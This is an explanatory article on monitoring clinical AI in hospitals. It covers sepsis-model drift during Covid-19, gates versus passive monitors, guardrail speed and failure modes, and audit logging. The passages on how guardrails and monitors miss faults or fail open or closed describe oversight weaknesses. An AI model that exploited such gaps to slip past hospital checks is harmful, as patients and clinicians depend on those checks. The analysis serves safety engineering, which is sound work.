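# Runtime monitoring of clinical AI without blocking its use

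## What a monitor of clinical AI watches and why it is needed

Clinical AI is software that does part of the work of care, such as estimating a risk, reading a scan or writing up a consultation. It is usually built by machine learning on past patients' records. Hospitals can test the software before they install it, but patients, equipment and habits keep changing afterwards while the software stays the same. Runtime monitoring means checking during daily use whether the software still works.

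In the spring of 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital was using a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, the leading American vendor of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment helps. Epic's model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meaning the percent chance of sepsis within the next six hours. The hospital had set its alert to go off at a score of 6, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. That April, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, the hospital turned the alerts off because nurses reported getting too many.

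Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The two were linked in the patients whose data were used to build the model, but the link was much weaker in a hospital full of Covid-19 patients. One of the letter's authors chaired the committee that made the decision, so this is an insider's account.

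Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first Covid-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

The counts don't show whether the extra alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy, and they point out that the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. But the change was visible early in the share of patients with an alert. In the week that began seven days after the first case, the 24 hospitals had 911 alerts a day, no more than usual, but the share of patients with an alert had already risen from 9% to 11%. A week later it was 15%.

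### Four systems, and two ways to check them

Four kinds of clinical AI go wrong in different ways. A risk score, such as one for sepsis, turns data in the patient's record into a probability. An image reader marks suspected disease on a scan or moves an urgent scan up the radiologist's queue. An AI scribe uses a language model (AI that produces text) to draft the note from the conversation between clinician and patient, and the clinician must correct and sign it. An agent is a language model that can use the health record's functions to place an order or book a visit by itself, often over several steps.

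Three of the four are now common in American hospitals. In a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks, 55% to help interpret images and 73% to draft notes from recorded visits (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The survey's list of sixteen uses does not include agents.

A hospital can check any of these systems before an output takes effect or afterwards. A pre-execution check, or gate, must pass before the system shows an output or carries out an action. A passive monitor observes the system's inputs, outputs and use, and raises alarms without delaying or stopping anything. For example, when an agent orders penicillin, a gate checks the patient's allergy list and holds the order if the list includes penicillin. A passive monitor does not stop the order, but it counts the agent's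 orders that conflict with an allergy and alerts the pharmacy when the count rises.

The monitor in this example does not protect the first allergic patient, which is a real drawback. But some faults are visible only across many cases. A gate would probably not have caught the Michigan problem, because a single sepsis alert for a feverish patient looks reasonable.

### Drift, failed guardrails and tired reviewers

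Papers on monitoring discuss drift more than any other fault. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them that can make a fixed model less reliable. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care well from laboratory tests and vital signs until its accuracy suddenly dropped. The drop coincided with a switch in data-management programs from CareVue to MetaVision. MetaVision recorded the same measurements slightly differently, and the model had depended on the way CareVue recorded them.

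A guardrail is a rule or model meant to stop an AI system from producing or acting on unsafe or out-of-scope output, and it can fail while the system it guards appears to work normally. Suppose a hospital forbids its AI scribe to document an examination that nobody performed, and a filter searches each draft for such sentences. The vendor then replaces the language model, the new model phrases its drafts differently, and the filter misses "lungs clear on both sides" in the note of a patient whose chest nobody listened to. The note reads well, and a busy clinician signs it. Documented cases are hard to find. Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article of January 2026, mentions hospitals that paused or limited generative tools after inaccurate or unhelpful output, but gives no detail on the safeguards in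 place.

A monitor also needs to watch the people who review the AI's output. Most clinical AI relies on a radiologist, nurse or physician to catch its errors, and their ability or effort to do so can decline, which is called oversight degradation. Mammography is the classic example. Early studies suggested that software that marks suspicious areas helped radiologists find cancer. Some later analyses, which Finlayson and colleagues cite, found that radiologists performed worse with it, apparently because they relied on the marks and looked less carefully elsewhere. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can occur without any change in the software, so a monitor that watched only the software would miss it.

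These faults show up in different places, so detecting them takes different measurements. The Digital Medicine Society recommends that hospitals monitor a sepsis model for accuracy, false positives and drift, and a generative chatbot for invented statements and toxic language, among other things. Neither set of measurements would detect that a radiologist has stopped examining the images.

### What changes when a model drifts

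Write *x* for a patient's inputs (age, temperature, laboratory values) and *y* for the outcome, here sepsis or no sepsis. A risk model is an estimate of p(y | x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, set out the standard definitions:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. The hospital treats different patients, but a patient with given inputs has the same risk as before.
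- Label shift: p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Influenza becomes more common in winter, while people who have it look as they always did.
- Concept drift: p(y | x) changes and p(x) stays the same. The same inputs now carry a different risk.

Real events rarely fit just one of these definitions, but the definitions clarify how the two accounts of the Michigan episode differ. One explanation is covariate shift, in which cancelled surgery simply left sicker patients on the wards. The scores may then have been right, and the hospital had a workload problem. The other is concept drift, in which fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis and the scores were wrong. Both produce more alerts per patient. A change in p(x) is visible on the day it happens, but telling the two explanations apart requires labels (who actually had sepsis), which arrive later.

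Covariate shift can still reduce a model's performance, because models often do poorly on kinds of patients that were scarce in their training data. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model for outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis whose AUROC, a measure of ranking explained below, was 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. The same problem arises when a model stays at one hospital but the patients change, as when the hospital merges with a rural clinic. Concept drift can be slow. In England, the spread of statins lowered the risk associated with a given set of cardiovascular risk factors, and a model fitted to earlier patients became miscalibrated over the years.

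Changes in workflow can disrupt a model even when the patients and their diseases stay the same, because hospital data record what staff do as well as what patients have. In one study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, the timing of a laboratory order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did, for up to 86% of tests. A physician who orders an unusual test at three in the morning is worried, and the model learns to treat the order as a sign of risk. If the hospital then adds that test to an order set, a bundle that staff request with one click for every admission, the order no longer indicates worry, and risk scores go up for everybody. Models that read images have the same weakness. One hip-fracture model relied heavily on which scanner had taken the picture.

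Changes in workflow can also corrupt the label. When the US Medicare agency introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the recorded death rate among sepsis patients fell. A monitor that compared a model's scores with billing codes would have raised a false alarm about thousands of missed cases because the codes had changed.

### The measures, on ten invented patients

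A table of ten patients is enough to illustrate all the usual measures of a risk model. The model below alerts when it predicts a risk of 40% or more. The last column shows what the scores would be if a software fault halved them.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Alert? | Sepsis? | Risk after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | yes | yes | 40% |
| B | 60% | yes | no | 30% |
| C | 50% | yes | yes | 25% |
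| D | 40% | yes | no | 20% |
| E | 30% | no | yes | 15% |
| F | 10% | no | no | 5% |
| G | 10% | no | no | 5% |
| H | 10% | no | no | 5% |
| I | 5% | no | no | 2.5% |
| J | 5% | no | no | 2.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags: A and C but not E, so 2 of 3, or 67%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves alone, here 5 of 7, or 71%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, 2 of 4, or 50%. (Engineers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".)

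AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients and does not depend on the alert threshold. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it. Three patients with sepsis and seven without make 21 pairs. Patient A outranks all seven patients without sepsis, C outranks six and E outranks five, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. A model that guessed at random would average 0.5.

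Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The ten risks add up to 3.0 and three patients had sepsis, so on average the model is right. A finer check fits the line

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A perfect model has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, high risks too high and low risks too low. With the slope held at 1, an intercept above 0 means that the model underestimates risk overall. Ten patients are far too few to fit such a line, which is one reason why calibration checks need patience.

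The fault halves every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.86. But the predicted total drops to 1.5 while three patients still get sepsis, so calibration is badly off. Only A now sets off an alert, so sensitivity falls to 33%, while specificity and positive predictive value rise to 100%. Nobody on the ward will complain, because every alert that a nurse sees is correct. Michigan's trouble came to light because there were too many alerts, whereas this fault suppresses them. A monitor should therefore track calibration alongside AUROC, especially since calibration tends to fail first.

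Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If sensitivity stays at 67% and specificity at 71%, but sepsis affects 10% of patients instead of 30%, the positive predictive value drops from 50% to about 21% with no change in the model. A fall in the share of correct alerts may therefore mean that the model is failing or only that fewer patients have the disease.

Clinical models can perform poorly from the start. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the Epic sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% in independent validation, so it missed two in three patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. Monitoring that compares a model only with its own past performance would not detect a model that was this poor on its first day.

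Drift can also be too small for any clinician to notice at the bedside, yet add up over thousands of admissions. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports how a sepsis model trained on intensive care data from 2008–2010 performed on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more sepsis case than it would have in its own period and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89 patients.

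### How many hospitals and manufacturers monitor

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of a federal survey, provides the best American figures on hospitals. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 79% reported some evaluation or monitoring after installation, and 58% reported it for all or most of their models. Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves only about 3% who said they did none.

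The 79% figure probably overstates how much monitoring hospitals do. The survey asked about "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" as a single item, so a hospital that checked a model once, a month after installation, could give the same answer as one that checks it daily. One well-informed employee, typically the chief information officer, answered for each hospital, and about half of the hospitals responded. Among independent hospitals, 38% evaluated or monitored all or most of their models, compared with 62% of hospitals that belong to a larger system.

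*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure, 58.1%, for the share of hospitals that monitor models at all. That figure comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, which used the same survey, and it matches the share of hospitals that monitor all or most models. The 2026 paper therefore understates how many hospitals do any monitoring.

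There is little newer evidence. Richwine and colleagues' report on the 2025 round of the survey gives no monitoring figures, and the 2024 question covered only predictive models. There seems to be no national figure for the monitoring of scribes, although they are now the most common use of AI in American hospitals. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* covers interviews with 27 health-system leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations with third-party AI, 92% had evaluated it, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment, and they did not agree on what "validation" meant. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of the field and found that nearly everyone recommends monitoring after installation, but that mature evidence from systems in routine care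 is sparse.

Dolin and colleagues, citing an earlier review, report that 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment, although the agency's own guidance stresses real-world performance monitoring. This is the usual figure for manufacturers, but it is only a proxy for how many monitor their products. A company may watch its product closely without having filed a plan, or file one and not follow it.

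Other counts of the FDA's records support the same conclusion, though they measure different things. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers clearances up to July 2023, found safety risks reported for 6.1% of devices and adverse events after marketing for 5.2%; 5.8% had a recall. The 5.2% is weak evidence of safety, because adverse events are poorly recorded. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events for such devices from 2010 through 2023 and found much of the information missing, vague or wrong. The database also has no way to record some of the most important risks, such as training data that do not resemble the patients on whom a hospital uses the device.

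## Choosing between a check before use and a watch afterwards

A passive monitor lets faulty outputs through until someone notices the fault and repairs it. A gate stops some of them immediately, but it slows down every output and wrongly holds some good ones, even when the AI system is working perfectly. A hospital can roughly estimate both drawbacks before building a monitor or a gate.

### The exposure calculation

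With a passive monitor, the number of patients exposed to a fault is

cases per day × share of cases with the fault × days to detect and respond.

Suppose an AI scribe drafts 600 notes a day and a software update introduces an error into 2% of them. If the hospital takes six days to detect and repair the fault, 72 faulty notes reach clinicians (600 × 0.02 × 6). A gate that checks notes before use and catches 80% of the faulty ones would let about 14 through in that time. But if the gate also stops 1% of sound notes, it holds about six of them every day, and somebody has to read and release each one.

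A gate that needlessly holds six sound notes a day holds about 2,200 a year. Suppose a fault occurs once a year and a monitor ends it after six days, with or without the gate. The gate then stops 58 faulty notes and needlessly holds about 38 sound notes for each one. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of notes, so it is the same for a clinic with 60 notes a day. The gate is worthwhile if a faulty note does more than 38 times as much harm as a needless hold, or about 3 times as much if the fault recurs every month. It is therefore clearly worthwhile for errors such as ordering penicillin for an allergic patient, but not for misspelt street names.

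A hospital with a gate still needs a monitor. In the example, 2.4 faulty notes a day get past the gate. If nobody notices the fault, 72 will reach clinicians in a month, as many as would in six days without a gate. The number of notes held rises from about 6 a day to about 15 when the fault begins, so a hospital can get an early warning by counting the holds, which takes almost no extra work.

### Real catch rates and false holds

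The percentages in the example are invented, and the real ones can be much worse. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written from the same 142 consultations. They found verified failures in 24.8% of notes, excluding invented identities and dates, which access to the patient's record might have prevented. At that rate, a gate that catches 80% of faulty notes would hold about 120 of the 600 notes every day. The share of sampled notes that failed ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on what counted as a failure.

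For free text, the gate is often an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested one on answers to 160 cardiology questions. Their software split each answer into single claims, had the judge compare each claim with European guidelines, and rewrote the claims that the judge rejected. The researchers checked all 606 initial rejections by hand. Of the rejected claims, 45–51% were real errors, and a single run caught 36–41% of the real errors. If the gate caught 40% of the 72 faulty notes in the example, 43 would get through.

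The rewriting reduced errors in the final answers to 1.7%, but it introduced 35% of the errors that remained. Holding a suspect output for a person to review avoids that problem but takes up the person's time.

Some false holds come from judges that read too literally. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a judge counted "lisinopril" in a clinical note as an error because the transcript used the drug's brand name, Zestril. The judge put the rate of invented content at 35.2%, while human annotators put it at 10.4%. Once the judge had instructions about synonyms and clinical inference, the gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points.

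Gates work far better when someone can write down exactly what they should check. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested gates on a medical agent that could look up patients' names and other identifiers. Each gate had an explicit criterion for whether a task needed identifiers. A gate run by the agent's own model allowed 0.9% of needless look-ups and blocked 1.3% of necessary ones. A gate run by a different model allowed no needless look-ups and blocked 0.6% of necessary ones, and a fixed rule based on task type made no mistakes. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the same criterion to decide which look-ups were necessary.

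### Faults that no single output reveals

No check before use, however accurate, could catch the software fault that halved every score in the table of ten invented patients. The fault cut Patient E's predicted risk from 30% to 15%, which looks plausible because many patients have a 15% risk. E later developed sepsis, but that doesn't prove the score wrong, since 15 in 100 patients with that risk would develop it anyway. The hospital can detect the fault only by looking back at hundreds of patients who scored 15% and finding that about 30% of them had sepsis.

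Other faults show up only across a sequence of steps. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives an insurance example in which a junior underwriter approves a policy with $8.2 million at stake, without the authority to do so, and an AI agent then tries to issue it. A check of the last step alone finds a valid command and an approval, so it lets the policy through. Only a check with access to the earlier steps can establish that the underwriter lacked the authority. A trainee's approval of a chemotherapy order that needs a consultant's signature could be missed in the same way. Engineers can build a check before use that keeps this history, but it can't use outcomes that haven't happened yet.

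Few studies of AI agents focus on faults that develop over time. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents by main concern, placing 105 under the agents' behaviour and only 14 under whether an agent stays valid over time.

### When one action can do irreversible harm

A monitor that raises an alarm within six days cannot help a patient killed by the first faulty order. *From Guardrails to Compilers* (Zheng, Chua and colleagues) describes an agent that suggests cancer drugs. Cetuximab is a standard drug for advanced bowel cancer, but doctors must not give it to patients whose tumour has an activating KRAS mutation. A gate can compare the proposed drug with the genetic report and block cetuximab whenever the report shows such a mutation. The rule is short and exact, and a mistake could put the patient through months of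 useless treatment.

Privacy is similar, because nobody can undo a look-up. An opinion article from ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, argues that an audit trail may prove that an answer drew on forbidden documents but comes too late to prevent it. Reviewing only the answers would miss many improper look-ups. Lee and colleagues tested five models, and three still made needless look-ups under the strictest written policy. Under that policy, 48–93% of all look-ups left no identifier in the answer.

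Even when harm is irreversible, a gate is justified only if it works and staff take it seriously. Zheng and colleagues have not built their system, and they cite evidence that clinicians override about 90% of drug alerts that ignore the individual patient's circumstances. A gate that staff override that often adds delay and very little protection. Better targeting can help. In a 2024 trial in intensive care, alerts tailored to the patient reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations. Zheng and colleagues would block hard contraindications outright and let clinicians override softer rules if they sign and give a reason.

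The main drawback of a clinical gate is that it can hold up sound proposals, and the best test so far does not show how often that happens. In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) built a gate for agents that arrange referrals and discharges, and planted known faults in the agents' proposals, such as an invented policy number or outdated patient data. The gate caught 91% of the faults in synthetic patient records and 87% in records from real patients. But it approved no proposals at all during the tests, partly because the records lacked required forms. The tests therefore give no usable false-hold rate, and without one a hospital cannot tell whether the gate is worth having.

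### How much delay each task tolerates

A gate delays every output while the computer checks it, usually for less than two seconds. Any output it holds then waits for a person, perhaps for hours. There is little published work on how much delay is acceptable, so the estimates below are based on the pace of each task.

Automated insulin dosing systems typically adjust the dose every five minutes, day and night. A check that takes a second does no harm, but no person can review 12 decisions an hour. A passive monitor is also too slow, because the patient would receive 12 doses even if the response took only an hour. That leaves fixed rules that correct the dose immediately. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), a language model proposes each dose, and a rule trims any dose that would push the insulin active in the body above a safe limit. A second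 rule cancels extra doses when glucose is close to a dangerous low and falling fast, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL a minute.

Stroke image triage has to be fast because brain tissue dies while an artery stays blocked. A one-second check is harmless, but holding the result for twenty minutes until a radiologist can review it makes the triage pointless, because the radiologist could have read the scan instead.

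**Sepsis alerts.** Zheng and colleagues cite New York's requirement that hospitals complete a set of sepsis tests and treatments within three hours, and evidence that deaths rise with each hour of delay. A check before use could hold an alert for a few minutes to see whether someone had mistyped a blood pressure, but it could not leave the alert in a queue overnight.

**Note drafting.** Notes are the easiest of the four to hold for a check because a draft can often wait until the end of a clinic. Holding them is harder when a clinician is waiting at the screen. The healthcare agent in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) took 2 to 2.6 seconds on average to respond, so an extra second and a half would be noticeable. Over 600 notes a day, the delay would add 15 minutes of waiting across the whole hospital.

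### How fast guardrails run

The average check time doesn't show the slow checks that users remember, so engineers also report percentiles. If the 99th percentile (P99) is 100 milliseconds (ms), one check in a hundred takes longer than that.

The most informative load test comes from outside medicine. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail at Uber that keeps customer-facing agents to their intended job. A language model reads each request and each response and answers with one word, allow or block. As the load rose from 5 to 50 requests a second, the median time stayed between 19 and 25 ms and the 90th percentile between 57 and 61 ms. The 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 ms, first exceeding the company's 100 ms target at 30 requests a second. These times leave out the network and the rest of the application. They also depend on the set-up, as the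 same model had a median of 95 ms in an earlier comparison of models.

In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, Broyde and Joshi (2026) compared a small classifier on a local computer with an AI judge reached over the internet. The judge took 15 to 62 times as long as the classifier, depending on the test set, but they tested both with one request at a time.

| Check | Typical time | Slow cases | Conditions |
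|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, allow or block (Pal and colleagues) | median 19–25 ms | P99 77–104 ms | 5–50 requests a second, network excluded |
| Fixed rules for agents' actions (Wu and colleagues) | median 79–111 ms | P95 461–798 ms | 1–32 simultaneous users, one workstation |
| Local classifier (Broyde and Joshi) | mean 24–39 ms | not reported | one request at a time |
| AI judge over the internet (Broyde and Joshi) | mean 0.57–1.61 s | not reported | one request at a time |

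In tests by Wu and colleagues, the slowest 5% of checks took at least four to ten times as long as the median. The gate still accounted for less than 1% of the total time, because the agent took about 25 seconds to prepare each proposal.

Slow checks matter more for agents that work in many steps. If an agent's task needs 20 checks and each has a 1% chance of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

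Checking each sentence while the model writes the next can avoid much of the delay. *SentGuard* (2026) analyses a guardrail that takes 36 ms to check a sentence, on responses of 16 sentences. Pausing after every sentence to check it adds 16 × 36 = 576 ms. Checking while the model writes adds only the 36 ms needed for the last sentence, as long as the model takes at least 36 ms to write each sentence.

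A guardrail can also gain speed by refusing long documents. Uber's guardrail refuses any prompt above 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which affects 2.1% of its traffic. A twenty-minute consultation can run to 3,000 words, which would nearly fill that limit before the guardrail's own instructions are added. A hospital that copied the limit would hold back the notes from its longest visits, which are often those of the most complicated patients.

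### Mixed designs

Hospitals can combine a fast, narrow check before use with a slower, more thorough review afterwards. For example, software can check an AI agent's order for allergies within milliseconds, and an AI judge can review all of the day's orders overnight for subtler problems.

A review after use can employ methods that would be too slow or raise too many false alarms in a check before use. When Masimov and colleagues combined three runs of their judge, it caught 71–80% of the real errors, about twice as many as one run. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used a detector that flagged almost every invented statement, but only 36–57% of its flags were correct. A second model then reread each flagged answer and discarded the false flags. The detector alone would have held back many sound answers if it had been used as a check before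 use, but in a later review its false flags only added computing time.

In the ClinGuard design of Wu and colleagues, a warning about a single action can stop that action. A trend across many actions, such as drift, can limit what the agent may do next but cannot stop an action already under way.

Two checks before use can also work, but only if engineers combine them properly. Broyde and Joshi tested their local classifier and the AI judge on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of which broke a rule. The classifier missed 9 of the 500 violations and the judge missed 7. When they sent every message the classifier flagged to the judge for a final decision, the pair missed 16. This happened because a violation got through if either check cleared it, and the two never missed the same message.

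The better version used two thresholds. The classifier released messages it scored as clearly safe, blocked those it scored as clearly unsafe, and sent only the unclear ones, 1.9–6.2% of all messages, to the slower judge. This version missed 3 to 6 violations. A hospital would have to measure these rates again, because in real use far fewer than half of all messages would break a rule, and clinical language is messier than synthetic text.

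### When the gate itself fails

A gate is software and can crash. Until someone repairs it, a crashed gate either lets everything through unchecked (failing open) or lets nothing through (failing closed). A gate that runs 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year.

A stall can have a trivial cause. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes gateways to language models that stalled because of their own health check. About every ten seconds, the check queried a database, and all other requests had to wait for the reply.

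*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that failing closed is the only acceptable default where regulations demand guaranteed control. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which is about robots, also favors failing closed but acknowledges that this may cause failures in time-critical work. ClinGuard fails closed too, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals would need contingency plans for when it is down.

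When deciding how a gate should fail, it helps to ask what happens to the patient if the output never arrives. If an ordering agent stops, a doctor can enter the order by hand, so its gate can fail closed. If a gate in front of sepsis alerts fails closed, nurses get no alerts and may assume that no patient shows signs of sepsis, so it should fail open. An insulin system should switch to a safe fallback, such as the patient's preset background dose, because unchecked doses and no insulin are both dangerous.

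Neither setting helps when the gate runs normally but gives wrong answers. *Governed MCP* (2026) states that its fail-closed rule covers an unavailable checking model, but not one that is confidently wrong. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the violation monitor missed 38.7% of violations. Hospitals therefore have to estimate a guardrail's misses separately, by checking a sample of the outputs it let through.

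A passive monitor cannot block care when it fails, but the failure is easy to miss because a working monitor with nothing to report also sends no alerts. The monitor therefore needs to send a regular signal that it is still running.

### Which to use

| Situation | Before use | Afterwards | If the gate breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orders drugs, with exact rules such as allergies | Gate that blocks | Count holds and overrides | Fail closed; staff order by hand |
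| Agent opens identifiable records | Rule based on the type of task | Review access logs, not only answers | Fail closed |
| Automated insulin dosing | Instant rules that trim or cancel doses | Review glucose and dose patterns | Preset background dose |
| Stroke image triage | At most an instant check of image type and quality | Monitor missed and delayed strokes | Fail open |
| Sepsis alerts | At most a quick check for impossible values | Monitor alert rates and calibration | Fail open |
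| Draft notes that a clinician signs | Fast rules for a few clear, serious errors | AI judge and human review of samples | Fail open; tell clinicians that the check is off |
| Replies sent directly to patients | Local classifier, with unclear cases sent to a slower judge | Review samples of released and blocked replies | Fail closed; refer patients to staff |
| Miscalibration or slow drift in any system | No gate can detect it | Passive monitor | Not applicable |

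## Recording what the system did

A passive monitor can find only the faults that appear in its records. Electronic health records already log who opened which chart, but not which model produced a risk score, what data the model used or what the nurse did about the score. Some of this information is soon lost because staff correct values and vendors replace models, so a hospital has to collect it while the AI system is running.

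### From the score to the alarm

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 works on the subject and outlined a basic design for a monitor. For a sepsis score, a full version has six steps:

1. The scoring software sends the score to the nurse's screen and a copy of the event to the monitor.
2. The copy waits in a queue, a temporary holding area, so that the scoring software never has to wait for the monitor.
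3. A separate program takes each event from the queue and stores it in a database where nobody can overwrite it.
4. Other programs add what the nurse did and, days or weeks later, whether the patient had sepsis.
5. The monitor computes signals from the stored records, such as the number of alerts per 100 patients or the share of scores with no recent lactate result (lactate is a blood marker of poor circulation).
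6. If a signal crosses its limit, the monitor alerts a named person.

Collecting outcome data is easy to postpone. The Mayo Clinic's Control Tower model predicts which inpatients need palliative care. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) reports that the team meant to collect data on which patients received it, but other work took priority. After two years of use, the team could tell from the monitor that the scores had changed, but not whether they were right.

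### Keeping the monitor from slowing care

The scoring software should send the monitor a copy of each record and continue without waiting for confirmation. If it had to wait, a full disk in the monitor could stop the sepsis alerts.

A queue protects care during an outage, but the monitor needs spare capacity to catch up afterwards. Control Tower runs about 80,000 times a day, or 56 times a minute. One night in 2019, a database that supplied the model was down from 1:45 to 6:00 a.m. If the monitor's own database were down for that long, about 14,000 events would pile up. A database that can store 600 events a minute would clear them in 26 minutes, but one that can store only 60 a minute would need more than two days because new events keep arriving. If the queue fills up, it should discard new copies and count them, because losing a known number of records is better than delaying an alert.

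Queues don't help if the monitor and the clinical software compete for the same computers. Mayo's team first ran Control Tower whenever a patient's laboratory values changed, but the load was too heavy, so they switched to running it every four hours. A monitor that searches the live patient database all day could also overload it, so the monitor should use a separate copy of the data.

A heartbeat is a regular signal that a monitor is still running. It can be a short message sent every minute to a program on a different computer, which alerts the on-call engineer if three messages in a row fail to arrive. A monitor can send heartbeats even when it is receiving no data, so a better test sends an invented patient's event through all six steps every few minutes and checks that a test alarm results. The hospital should also compare the number of outputs the AI system produced with the number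 of records stored.

Mayo's team used a simple version of this check, charting how many times the model ran each day. A count of zero suggests a broken data feed or a crashed model. But the team looked at the charts only on Mondays and Thursdays, so a fault on a Thursday afternoon could go unnoticed until Monday. Faust recommends automatic alerts for failed jobs. Failures at Mayo often had mundane causes, such as a server reboot that nobody had told the team about, a security certificate update or an upgrade of the health record.

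### One complete record

The table shows two invented records, one for a sepsis score and one for a note drafted by an AI scribe.

| Field | Sepsis score | AI-drafted note |
|---|---|---|
| Event and patient | Event number, coded patient number | Event number, coded patient and visit numbers |
| Times | Inputs read 03:00:02; score produced 03:00:03; alert shown 03:00:05 | Visit ended 10:42; draft ready 10:43 |
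| Version | Model 2.1; alert threshold 6%; list of laboratory codes dated 4 May | Language model version; prompt template 14; model settings |
| Inputs as seen | Temperature 38.4 °C (measured 02:40); heart rate 112 (02:55); white cells 13.1 (21:10 the day before) | Transcript; medication list as it stood at 10:42 |
| Missing | Lactate, never measured | Allergy list; 40 seconds of inaudible speech |
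| Output | Risk 7%, alert | Full text of the draft |
| Guardrail decisions | Check for impossible values: passed | Examination filter, version 3: removed one sentence, passed the rest |
| Who saw it | Night nurse, 03:06 | Physician, 12:15, open for 48 seconds |
| What they did | Dismissed the alert 03:07; ordered lactate 03:20 | Deleted one line and signed 12:16; signed text stored |
| Added later | Whether the patient had sepsis | Corrections, complaints, results of any sample review |

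The log needs a timestamp for each input because old data can distort a score. BEACON, a model used in intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland, warns of failing circulation. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) examined its scores for patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. The average predicted risk was 18% when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, and 1% when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors who order few tests are not worried. Tests before installation had not shown how large this effect was because they excluded times when lactate or blood pressure was missing.

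For an AI scribe, recording the prompt matters as much as recording the model, because the hospital or vendor can change the prompt without changing the model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a health system that reviews gaps in follow-up care after introducing a note-drafting assistant. The reviewers need to know which version, prompt template and settings were in use at each affected visit, and when they changed.

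Guardrail records should include the outputs that passed as well as those the guardrail stopped. If the examination filter used to remove 30 sentences a day and now removes none, either the drafts have improved or the filter has failed. Reviewers can find out which by reading a sample of the drafts that passed, but only if the hospital kept them.

The record should also distinguish a clinician's agreement from no response. PACS-AI is an open-source platform that runs image-reading models at six Canadian hospitals. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians at the Montreal Heart Institute rated 14.9% of the models' reports, and that 78% of the ratings were positive. Clinicians reviewed flagged and disputed cases more often than others, so the 78% figure doesn't measure accuracy. Counting every unrated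 report as correct would be worse, because it would raise the apparent approval rate to about 97%.

### MedLog, a common format

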